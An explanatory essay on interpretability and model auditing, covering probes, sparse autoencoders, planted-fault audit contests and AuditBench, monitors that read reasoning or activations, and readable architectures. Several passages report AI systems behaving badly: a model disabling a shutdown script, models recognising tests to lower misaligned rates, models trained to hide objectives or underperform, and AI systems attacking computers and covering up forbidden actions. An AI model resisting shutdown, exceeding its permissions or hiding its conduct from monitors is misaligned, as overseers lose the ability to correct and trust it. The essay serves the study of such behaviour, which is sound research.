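Researchers have nevertheless found clear circuits, some of them in real language models. Barez and colleagues discuss induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue a repeated pattern. If "Mrs Dalloway" appeared earlier in a text and "Mrs" appears again, an induction head raises the score of "Dalloway". They also mention a circuit that identifies indirect objects. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, an early language model, continues with "Mary". Researchers traced this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the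 parts that carry information from one word to another.

These successes show that people can understand some parts of trained networks. They don't show that most of a large model can be understood, because researchers chose behaviours that looked simple. The explanation of how GPT-2 small picks the name "Mary" also covers only a tiny share of what the model can do, and the model is itself tiny by current standards.

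Others object that we rely on people even though they are opaque too. Sharkey and colleagues agree that nobody has a mechanistic account of how a person writes a paragraph. But we have long experience of people's mistakes, and most drivers who can handle one rainy road can handle another. Networks may fail in less familiar ways, such as identifying a fish by looking for fingers. The comparison is a good reason not to reject a module merely for being opaque, but it doesn't make the module easier to understand.

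### Networks as such and the usual way of training them

Being a neural network does not by itself make a system opaque. Neurons can compute AND and NOT, so an engineer could build Version B's addition rule as a network by hand and write down the purpose of every neuron. That network would be as easy to understand as any other logic circuit.

The complexity results apply to neural networks as a class. Superposition is also possible in any network, because a layer can store more features than it has dimensions if few are active at once. Neither means that a particular network must be unreadable. The lack of a design document comes from learning, so a learned decision tree would lack one too. The length of a full description depends mostly on how much the model has learned.

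Of these difficulties, the blurred borders between functions are the most closely tied to the usual way of training, and developers can partly restore clear borders. The amount of overlap between features also seems to depend on training, and some researchers now train networks with most of their weights fixed at zero to make the circuits easier to trace. Redundant mechanisms like the two in the comparison network might also become rarer if training penalized each extra connection. But a model that had learned a million unrelated facts would still need a very long description, even if it stored them in an orderly way.

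## Whether access to the internals helps an auditor

An auditor can learn from a network's internals without understanding all of them. A partial explanation may answer a specific question, such as whether a model favours its developer's products. Casper and colleagues, who defined the access classes described earlier, argued in 2024 that querying a model is not enough for a rigorous audit. As far as was publicly known, outside auditors of the leading systems had until then relied mostly on queries. Researchers have since tested the argument by planting faults in models and comparing how often auditors find them with different tools.

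### Why queries might not be enough

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors without access to a system's internals are likely to miss backdoors, adversarial examples and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), because they cannot try every input. These auditors also cannot examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the refusal might come from the model itself or from a filter in front of it. If it comes from the filter, the model is still dangerous when someone runs it without the filter.

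Query results also depend on how the auditor designs the queries. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the cause of the errors. A lender's model could pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its calculations still depend on an applicant's ethnicity. Casper and colleagues add that explanations based only on inputs and outputs are often unreliable.

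Studying a model's mechanisms is the only technique added by full access that requires the auditor to understand how the model works internally. Auditors can use gradients to search for failures more efficiently without that understanding, and fine-tuning can reveal harmful abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out. If a little fine-tuning leads a model to output working instructions for a weapon, the auditor has learned something important without knowing how the model stores them.

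In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave auditing inputs and outputs as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is plausible for the source code of a trained network, but it is not an argument against giving auditors the weights.

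### Tools that read activations

The simplest tool that uses a network's internals is a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's activations as input. An engineer can build a probe that detects questions about weapons by recording the activations for many prompts about weapons and many about other things, then fitting a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. The network computes its activations anyway, so running the probe adds almost no computation.

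The engineer could also use a probe to look for the first digit in Version A of the digit adder. If the probe recovered the digit from a middle layer 98% of the time, that layer would contain the information, but later layers might still ignore it. To use a probe, the engineer also has to know in advance what to look for.

Sparse autoencoders were designed to find features that nobody has listed beforehand. A sparse autoencoder learns a large collection of directions, *d*₁ to *d*ₘ, usually many more than the layer has dimensions, and approximates each vector of activations *a* as

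*a* ≈ *s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + … + *s*ₘ*d*ₘ,

where no strength *s* is negative and nearly all are zero. A common way to train it is to minimize the error of this approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths.

The three overlapping features from the previous section show what the penalty does. A photograph with a wheel and fur gave the total (0.5, 0.866). Strengths of 1 for wheel, 1 for fur and 0 for lettering reproduce this total exactly. So do strengths of 2, 2 and 1, because the three vectors add up to zero. The strengths sum to 2 in the first description and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours the first, which is correct. But a photograph with all three features would give a total of zero, and the penalty would then favour the incorrect description in which all three are absent.

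The directions are initially unlabelled, so a language model usually reads passages on which a feature is strongly active and writes a short label for it. The label may be too broad or wrong.

Some newer tools translate activations into sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training two copies of a model together. One turns a vector of activations into text, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward text that is true or easy to read, but the descriptions became more informative as training went on. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed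 signs that the model's activations represented a situation as a test when its output did not mention one. The researchers corroborated such findings with other methods.

An auditor with access to a model's internals can also change its activations while it runs. A steering vector is typically the difference between the activations for two contrasting sets of prompts, and adding or subtracting it shifts the model's behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case involving Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%. Steering alters the model, so 8% may not be the rate in ordinary use either, but the case shows that access to the internals can expose a misleading result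 that an auditor who only ran the tests would have reported.

### Searching for a planted behaviour

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran this kind of audit as a contest. They trained a language model to exploit supposed errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this objective. For example, it might add chocolate to a recipe where it did not belong, because invented training documents had said that reward models favour chocolate. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send queries, did not.

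This is limited evidence for inside access, because only one team worked without it. That team also lacked the training data, so the result cannot show how much the weights contributed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. In a separate contest run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, querying the models was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

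In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the search thousands of times. They gave copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with public weights, one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to disclose the behaviour. The milder version of this training used only examples of discreet answers, and the stricter version also penalized answers that revealed the behaviour. The combinations of behaviour, implanting method and secrecy training produced 56 models.

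The investigating agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was investigating and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run it listed ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. The agent did 16 runs with each tool on every model.

| Tool, in addition to chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
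| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose opening words are supplied, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, with prompts written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work through prompts. They did well only when a second language model generated a large and varied set of prompts for the agent. Without the second model, the agent often did not use the tools, and in two thirds of the runs that offered raw-text continuation, the agent never tried it.

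The tools that read or altered activations helped with one group of models, those trained on documents and given the milder concealment training. Five such tools averaged a 46.9% success rate on this group, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. The tools made almost no difference for models trained on conversations and given the same concealment training. With the stricter concealment training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 points for models trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on conversations.

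An extra tool can mislead the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misconduct they did not engage in, and the agent then investigated it. In other runs, the agent failed to use good evidence. One model had learned to write programs that passed particular tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a real clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

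A sparse autoencoder did help with a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. It raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16 by drawing attention to features about regulation and governance. Activation oracles reached 14, and two of the prompting tools reached 15.

These figures depend heavily on how the behaviour got into the model. Raw-text continuation succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models trained on documents with the milder concealment training, probably because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to write similar text when given a blank page. On models trained on conversations with the stricter concealment training, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of training best resembles how a future model might acquire a fault. They also expect a more capable agent to make better use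 of the tools, and Haiku 4.5 was not among the most capable models of its generation.

The "black-box" tools in the comparison also let auditors supply the opening words of an answer and remove the conversation format, which an ordinary chat window does not allow. An auditor with only a chat window would be closer to the 35.5% than to the 58.0%, so a developer who wants a good audit by queries may have to provide a better interface.

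Comparisons of this kind can easily overstate the value of an inside tool, because a tool that reads activations may seem to reveal something that the auditor could have found by asking better questions. *Pando* (2026) controls for this by training language models to follow small decision trees and varying whether the models explain their decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, prompting alone did at least as well as every inside tool. When they were missing or misleading, methods that use gradients to estimate which inputs drove a decision did better than prompting.

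### Thirty-two models of stroke patients

Small models with named inputs are much easier to audit. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models on data from a large trial of stroke patients. Each model took 25 inputs, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient was conscious, and predicted either death within six months or the combined outcome of death or dependency at six months. For each outcome, they trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine (a readable sum of curves), a set of decision trees and a small neural network. They then made three faulty copies of each of these eight models, for a total of 32, including the originals.

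The models express risk as log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the predicted probability. One kind of planted fault lowered the log-odds by 1 for a particular group, which turns a risk of 50% into about 27%. Another reversed the effect of a known risk factor. A third raised or lowered the log-odds by 1 above a certain age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's language model, audited each of the 32 models three times. It could write code to send patients' details to the model under audit and receive predictions, but it could not see that model's weights. It was told to give an explanation and a list of problems, but not that anyone had planted a fault. A program judged the replies by rules fixed before the audits began.

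Astra found the planted fault in 69 of the 72 runs on faulty models. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result is better counted as 23 of 24 faults found, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. It missed only the weakest of the reversed risk factors. Astra listed the planted fault first among the problems in 68 of the successful runs.

The lists were long, however. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check, although Liu and Yang had expected at most 10%. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, usually one of the small steps that tree-based models contain by design. About 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. Runs on clean models produced more reports on average (17.3) than runs on faulty ones (10.0). A hospital would need to check each report before acting on it, which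 is possible with further queries.

Astra also wrote a formula to imitate each model. These formulas reproduced nearly all the variation in the models' log-odds (mean R² 0.976), but the median formula had 128 terms, too many for a doctor to take in. A simpler formula of 42 terms, fitted by a standard method, reached an R² of 0.959.

For the two clean neural networks, Liu and Yang also ran audits with the weights loaded. R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. The small difference is not surprising, because the networks had only one or two hidden layers of 8 to 32 neurons. An auditor can learn how such a network uses age by changing the age and holding the other 24 inputs fixed, but can't vary the shape of a 7 in an image by changing one pixel at a time.

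The planted faults were also large and affected many patients. Each subgroup with lowered risks, for example, contained 6% to 13% of the training patients. A fault could instead affect only one exact combination of age, blood pressure and delay. With 60 ages, 150 pressures and 49 delays in whole hours, there are 441,000 combinations. An auditor who tried 100,000 at random would have about a 20% chance of testing the faulty one, and would then have to notice a single odd prediction among 100,000.

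The instructions named the three kinds of fault to look for, although they did not say that any were present. A conventional program written to find these faults, using a list of known risk factors, found all 24. The experiment therefore cannot show how well Astra would find kinds of fault not named in its instructions, where a general auditor would be most useful.

An accurate description of a model may also not hold for patients. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, but only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for random pairs of inputs. Much of what the models contained beyond the established risk factors was apparently noise, which an accurate audit would reproduce.

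### Faults that nobody planted

A planted behaviour may leave unusually clear traces. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, therefore looked for odd behaviour that had arisen by itself. In one example, the language model Gemma 3 27B explained a short program containing this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
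}
```

With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave a wrong range in 26 of 30 answers, typically 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, it made the error in only 1 of 30. The misleading names evidently caused most of the mistakes.

An AI agent carried out thousands of investigations like this, with 5 to 15 experiments in each. The researchers then gave a second agent a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as a change if it moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as no change if it moved the rate by at most 15. In some runs the second agent could also use an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

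None of the three tools improved the agent's predictions on either of the two models in the main test. This was still true when two other language models were tried in the agent, and after extensive attempts to improve the instructions. The tools' output often described both the feature the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never included a causal link between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output made the causal link explicit in only 0.6% of cases.

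Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the same tools did well with planted behaviours. If training has implanted a secret interest in some subject, that subject may show up in the activations when nothing in the prompt refers to it, and an auditor can look for whatever is out of place. Gemma's mistake came from two words that were already in the prompt, so the agent learned nothing new by finding them in the activations.

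The test favours queries in one respect, because its correct answers came from editing prompts. It also excluded methods that alter activations or trace circuits, which might reveal causes more directly. The researchers acknowledge that tools that use the internals are most valuable where no edit to the prompt can settle the question. Still, it is hard to know how far to trust a tool on those questions if it does not help with causes that people can check.

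The experiments weaken one part of Casper and colleagues' argument. Current tools for interpreting activations do not reliably give an auditor more information than well-chosen queries do. None of the experiments tested the parts of the argument that do not depend on understanding the internals, namely that gradients help an auditor find harmful inputs and that fine-tuning reveals dormant abilities.

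### When reasoning leaves no written trace

Many auditors of language models also read the reasoning that recent models write out before they answer, which is often the easiest way to find out what went wrong. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They first read its reasoning, which suggested that it had received two conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutting down took priority, the model always complied, so they never needed to examine its activations.

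Anthropic's interpretability team expects it to become harder to monitor models by reading what they write. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of the important computation happens only in the activations, monitors that read text will miss more, so Anthropic's team also wants monitors that read activations.

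According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), a newsletter on safety research, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind already use probes as a first check for misuse and pass suspicious cases to a language model. The second check is necessary because harmful exchanges are rare. Suppose that 100 out of a million exchanges are harmful, and that a probe flags 95% of these but also 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 10,000 exchanges, of which only 95 are harmful, and the language model will have to read those 10,000 instead of the full million.

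These monitors are trained to detect people misusing a model. Misuse is easier to train for than misconduct by the model itself, because developers can collect plenty of examples of dangerous requests. Even so, Google DeepMind found that known jailbreaks for cyberattacks got past every method it tried more than 1% of the time. Anthropic also runs monitors that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

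The planted-fault experiments do not refute the case for activation monitors. In most of these experiments, the fault appeared in the model's outputs, so an auditor with good enough prompts had a chance of finding it. Activation monitors are meant for cases where the outputs look normal, but in those cases nobody has an independent way to check the monitor's results.

### The retreat from complete explanations

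Both companies' teams once hoped to explain entire networks. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, had moved away from that hope by July 2025. The notes to an interview with Robert Wiblin describe a more modest aim of identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other safety methods to fill the gaps. On 1 December 2025 the team announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering and turned to problems whose solution would help make advanced AI safe.

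Sparse autoencoders were a large part of the reason. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, mostly measuring how accurately they rebuilt activations from a small number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable for the tool to be useful. Results on practical tasks were often disappointing. For example, the team had expected classifiers built on readable features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Nanda and colleagues still consider sparse autoencoders useful for finding things that nobody thought to look for. For a question already chosen, they recommend starting with prompts, written reasoning and probes, and using complicated methods only if these fail.

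Some readers objected that the most important discoveries in science come from curiosity, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance what their work would be good for. Others replied that most progress comes from small practical steps. Nanda and colleagues agree that part of the field should keep pursuing the ambitious goal, but they think too many researchers already prefer it.

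Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly tried to break models down into understandable parts and explain how the parts work together. A complete account proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also has more incidents to explain, because AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led to each decision.

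In November 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the neurons of language models are easier to read than most researchers assume. According to the summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model increased the prediction error by only 2.9%, and most neurons had a single identifiable role. If these results hold widely, the overlap between features may be less of an obstacle than it seemed. But Goodfire studied models with public weights, and outsiders cannot repeat the work on the leading companies' models without the access that Casper and colleagues asked for.

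## Neural networks built to be readable

Researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to look for readable structure in a trained network, even though training didn't require any. Developers can instead require it from the start, by choosing a type of model whose parts have meanings or by changing how a network trains. The usual objection is that readable models predict less well. The size of the gap depends on the data and on how much of the model has to be readable.

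### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that courts, hospitals and other institutions making serious decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black-box ones. Many explanations come from a second, simpler model fitted to imitate the first. If the two models agree in 90% of cases, the simpler one is wrong about the original in the other 10%, and even when they agree, their reasons may differ. If they agreed in every case, the institution could use the simpler model instead of the original.

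This only helps if a simple model can be accurate enough. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Rudin reasoned that a large set of accurate models will often include a simple one, so it is worth searching for. On data from a county in Florida, for example, three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again.

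The weak point is the word "often". Training Version A of the digit adder from a thousand random starting points may produce a thousand accurate but unreadable networks. A large set of good models makes it reasonable to search for a simple one but doesn't guarantee success. Rudin made the claim mainly for tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests, and found that complex methods often have little or no advantage on well-prepared data of this kind.

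The Rashomon effect also makes explanations of a finished model less useful. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which models with nearly identical accuracy gave contradictory explanations, with the same input counting for a decision in one model and against it in another. Even a perfectly faithful explanation therefore describes only one of the models that training could have produced.

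### Additive models

An additive model gives every input its own curve and adds up the results:

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

The explainable boosting machine, which Liu and Yang included in their audit of stroke models, builds these curves from thousands of small decision trees. Each tree uses one input and corrects a little of the error that the earlier trees left. The training program repeatedly cycles through the inputs, then adds up all the trees for each input, such as age, to form a single curve.

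Suppose such a model predicts the risk that a patient with pneumonia will die, in log-odds. The baseline is −2.0, an age of 75 adds 0.8, fast breathing adds 0.7 and a history of asthma subtracts 0.5. The total is −1.0, or a risk of 27%. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues reported a similar asthma term in a model trained on data from real patients. The term was negative because the hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where more of them survived, and not because asthma protects against pneumonia. A doctor who notices the term can set it to zero, which raises the predicted risk in the example to 38%.

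A tester might find the same pattern in a small neural network by sending it queries, but could not remove it by changing one number. Additive models also make some proofs trivial. A tester can check that a higher income never counts against a loan applicant by looking at one curve, and can find an upper bound on the model's output by adding up the highest points of all the curves.

The price is that separate curves cannot represent how inputs combine. No additive model can tell whether two inputs of 0 or 1 differ, because

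F(0, 0) + F(1, 1) = F(0, 1) + F(1, 0)

always holds, and the task needs two low values on the left and two high ones on the right. Explainable boosting machines therefore add terms for selected pairs of inputs, which people can still inspect as two-dimensional charts. With 25 inputs there are already 300 possible pairs, so a model that used them all would be hard to read.

Pixels are a much worse fit for additive models. Moving a handwritten 7 slightly to the right changes many of the 784 inputs but not the digit, and a curve for one pixel's brightness explains nothing. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, likewise judge simple additive models insufficient for complex language tasks. Rudin's claim about accuracy is therefore most plausible for tables, though people dispute it there too. In 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported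 that TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on millions of artificial tables, beat carefully tuned tree-based methods on data sets of up to 10,000 rows. A small gain in accuracy may matter little to a court, but for a company screening a billion payments for fraud, a gain of a tenth of a percentage point means a million more payments classified correctly.

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs, stack additive models in layers. Two layers can multiply two inputs, which a single additive model cannot do. For the inputs 3 and 5, the first layer computes x + y = 8 and x² + y² = 34. The second layer squares the 8, subtracts 34 and halves the result, which gives 15. Each function in a KAN takes one input, so anyone can plot it as a curve, and researchers can sometimes replace it with a short formula. But Gao, Meng and colleagues report that KANs are often slow and unstable to train, and do worse than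 ordinary networks as they grow. Barez and colleagues consider them unproven at the scale of large language models.

### Concept bottlenecks

In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described the concept bottleneck, in which one part of a network estimates the values of human-chosen concepts from an image and a second part predicts the answer from those values alone. They graded arthritis in knee X-rays using concepts such as bone spurs and joint narrowing. The training data must include the correct value of every concept as well as the correct answer.

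A digit reader could use three concepts, each with a value between 0 and 1, and compute the score of each digit as a weighted sum. Here is how it might score an image of a smudged 9:

| Concept | Value | Contribution to 8 | Contribution to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper loop | 0.9 | 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 | 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 |
| Lower loop | 0.8 | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 | −4 × 0.8 = −3.2 |
| Straight stem | 0.9 | −2 × 0.9 = −1.8 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 |
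| Total | | 3.3 | 1.3 |

The model outputs 8. A person looking at the image sees that the lower loop is only a smudge and sets its value to 0. The scores change to 0.9 for an 8 and 4.5 for a 9, which makes the answer correct. A tester can't correct an ordinary network this way, because it has no value that stands for the lower loop. The bottleneck also lets the tester examine the two parts separately, using concept labels as the oracle for the first and reading the weights of the second.

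Koh and colleagues reported accuracy close to that of ordinary networks on X-rays and photographs of birds, two areas where experts already had good lists of what to look for. If a list leaves out something important, a strict bottleneck discards it and the predictions become less accurate.

The missing information may instead get through the concept values, which researchers call leakage. The three concepts above do little to separate a 1 from a 7, since both have a stem and no loops. If both parts train together on the final answer, the first might learn to give the lower loop a value of 0.02 for every 1 and 0.08 for every 7. A weight of 100 in the second part turns these into 2 and 8, enough to tell the digits apart. Rounded to yes or no, the values are all correct, because neither digit has a lower loop. But if someone corrects the 0.08 to the true value of 0, the network may classify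 the 7 as a 1.

Rounding can also test for leakage. If predictions get much worse when the second part receives only rounded values, the exact values probably carried extra information, although some of it may have been legitimate uncertainty about a faint loop. Developers can prevent this kind of leakage by training the second part on the true yes-or-no labels, but then the model cannot tell a 1 from a 7. Adding a side channel for whatever the concepts miss restores accuracy by letting part of the prediction bypass the named concepts.

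Madsen and colleagues point out that leakage can make a concept's label wrong, or at least incomplete, without making its contribution to the explanation wrong. If a concept labelled "sports" also carries information about gender, its contribution still correctly predicts what will happen when someone changes the concept's value.

An early attempt to make the neurons of language models more readable had a similar result. Researchers used an activation function that made the strongest neurons suppress the others, and more neurons came to represent a single feature each. But according to Barez and colleagues, the suppressed neurons still carried many overlapping features at low strength, and a later step in the network amplified them again.

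### Transformers with most weights set to zero

Developers can also simplify a network's connections without deciding in advance what its parts should mean. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, keeping half of the weights 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −1.2 would leave 0.9, 0, 0 and −1.2. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the share. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

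A neuron with so few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many others, so there is less room for superposition. To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each one, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task well when every other neuron or channel was frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only this circuit made the model much worse at the task.

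The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, single or double. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which closing mark the model predicts. The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they examined by hand.

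Another circuit determines whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.05, a simple list with one opening bracket in 30 tokens (words or pieces of code) averages 0.033 and gets one closing bracket. A nested list with two opening brackets in the same number of tokens averages 0.067 and gets two. But the method should fail on a long nested list, because two brackets in 50 tokens average only 0.04. It should also fail on a simple list if an earlier comment contains a stray bracket.

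Gao and colleagues tried both kinds of input, and the model failed as predicted. The long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting mistakes on new inputs from an account of the mechanism is stronger evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone. A tester could use the same method to find faults that random samples of code would rarely reveal.

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main results but also presented evidence that the circuits do not match what the models compute. A search for the smallest circuit that can do a task may find one that works when the rest of the network is frozen, even if the full network normally does the task differently. The network with two redundant ways of comparing a and b had the same problem. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing neurons at their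 averages is an imperfect test and that full confidence would require a stricter one.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights without choosing tasks. They took non-zero weights from several transformers, set each one to zero on its own and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short programs describing those places, such as "after a verb of speaking". To test a description, the researchers restored the weight only where the description applied, and then only where it did not. They counted a description as good if at least 75% of the weight's effect returned in the first test, at most 25% returned in the second, and the description applied to no more than half of the text.

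In one of OpenAI's sparse models, 15.0% of the non-zero weights had a description that reliably passed when tested on new text. In the fairest comparison, between two models with the same design that were both trained on simple stories, the rate was 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the ordinary one. A second ordinary model had a rate of 0.4%. Sparse training helps, but most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no adequate short description. Even a successful description shows only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the calculation.

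Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, in training and in use, as ordinary models of similar ability. Computer chips are designed for full matrices and gain little from scattered zeros. Making a model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both its ability and its readability, but the team struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect to train leading models this way. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the extra computing "a terrible cost", accepted because sparse training makes the circuits so clean.

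The team hopes instead to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. In early experiments they trained a sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A sparse model trained only on, say, examples of deception might be practical to train even if one that covered everything was not.

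### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in 2026, applies the concept bottleneck to a language model with about 8 billion parameters. Unlike most language models, it learns to fill in hidden words, which it does in blocks of up to 64 tokens.

Guide Labs first built a list of concepts broad enough for text of every kind. A language model wrote about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages, and a program grouped these into more than 33,000 concepts, from subjects such as politics to qualities such as a formal tone. Another model then marked which concepts appeared in each of 11 billion training passages. In a blind test, people rated some of the automatically generated concept names alongside names that other people had written for the same groups of words. The automatic names scored slightly higher, at 3.98 against 3.50 out of 5.

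Just before Steerling scores the possible words, its concept module splits the final activations into three parts. The first is a weighted sum of named concepts. The second is a weighted sum of unnamed concepts that the model learns by itself. There are about three times as many of these as named ones. The third is a residual for whatever the other two leave out. Each word's score is the sum of the contributions from these parts. If "goal" has a score of 5, the concept "football" might contribute 3, an unnamed concept 1.5 and the residual 0.5. A tester can tell without running the model that removing football's contribution would lower the score to 2.

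This arithmetic would be exact even if the concepts meant nothing, because the residual always makes up the difference. The named concepts get their meaning from training, which penalises wrong concept values and randomly suppresses part of the residual. After the main training, named and unnamed concepts together accounted for about 88% of the total size of the contributions. Madsen and colleagues do not separate the two, so this figure does not show how much came from the named concepts. They also tried removing the residual from a smaller model, but performance fell enough that they kept it.

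The module contains only about 4% of Steerling's parameters. The rest belong to a transformer that is no easier to read than usual, so a tester can see that football raised the score of "goal" but not how the earlier layers detected that the text was about football. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to have made the entire model understandable.

The module still allows some useful tests. A tester can suppress a concept and see how the text changes, or hide a word in the prompt to measure that word's effect. Hidden words are a normal input for Steerling, whereas in most language models a blank can change the output because it is unfamiliar. The tester can also retrieve training passages that resemble an answer, although resemblance doesn't prove that those passages caused it. Steering towards a concept is less reliable. In a test of 72 random concepts, the model's text scored an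 average of 1.25 out of 2 for expressing the concept and 1.06 out of 2 for quality.

To test whether the concept module reduces performance more as models grow, Madsen and colleagues trained families of smaller models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of compute. They found a small, fixed change in how performance improved with compute, not a growing penalty. Four measures of interpretability, including how accurately the model detected concepts, improved with scale. The trend from the small models predicted an error of 2.61 for Steerling on their measure, and the actual error was 2.72. However, the trend is hard to interpret because the module accounts for about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, which holds the smallest models back and makes later improvement look faster.

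Here is how Steerling's average benchmark scores compare with those of other open models of similar size:

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

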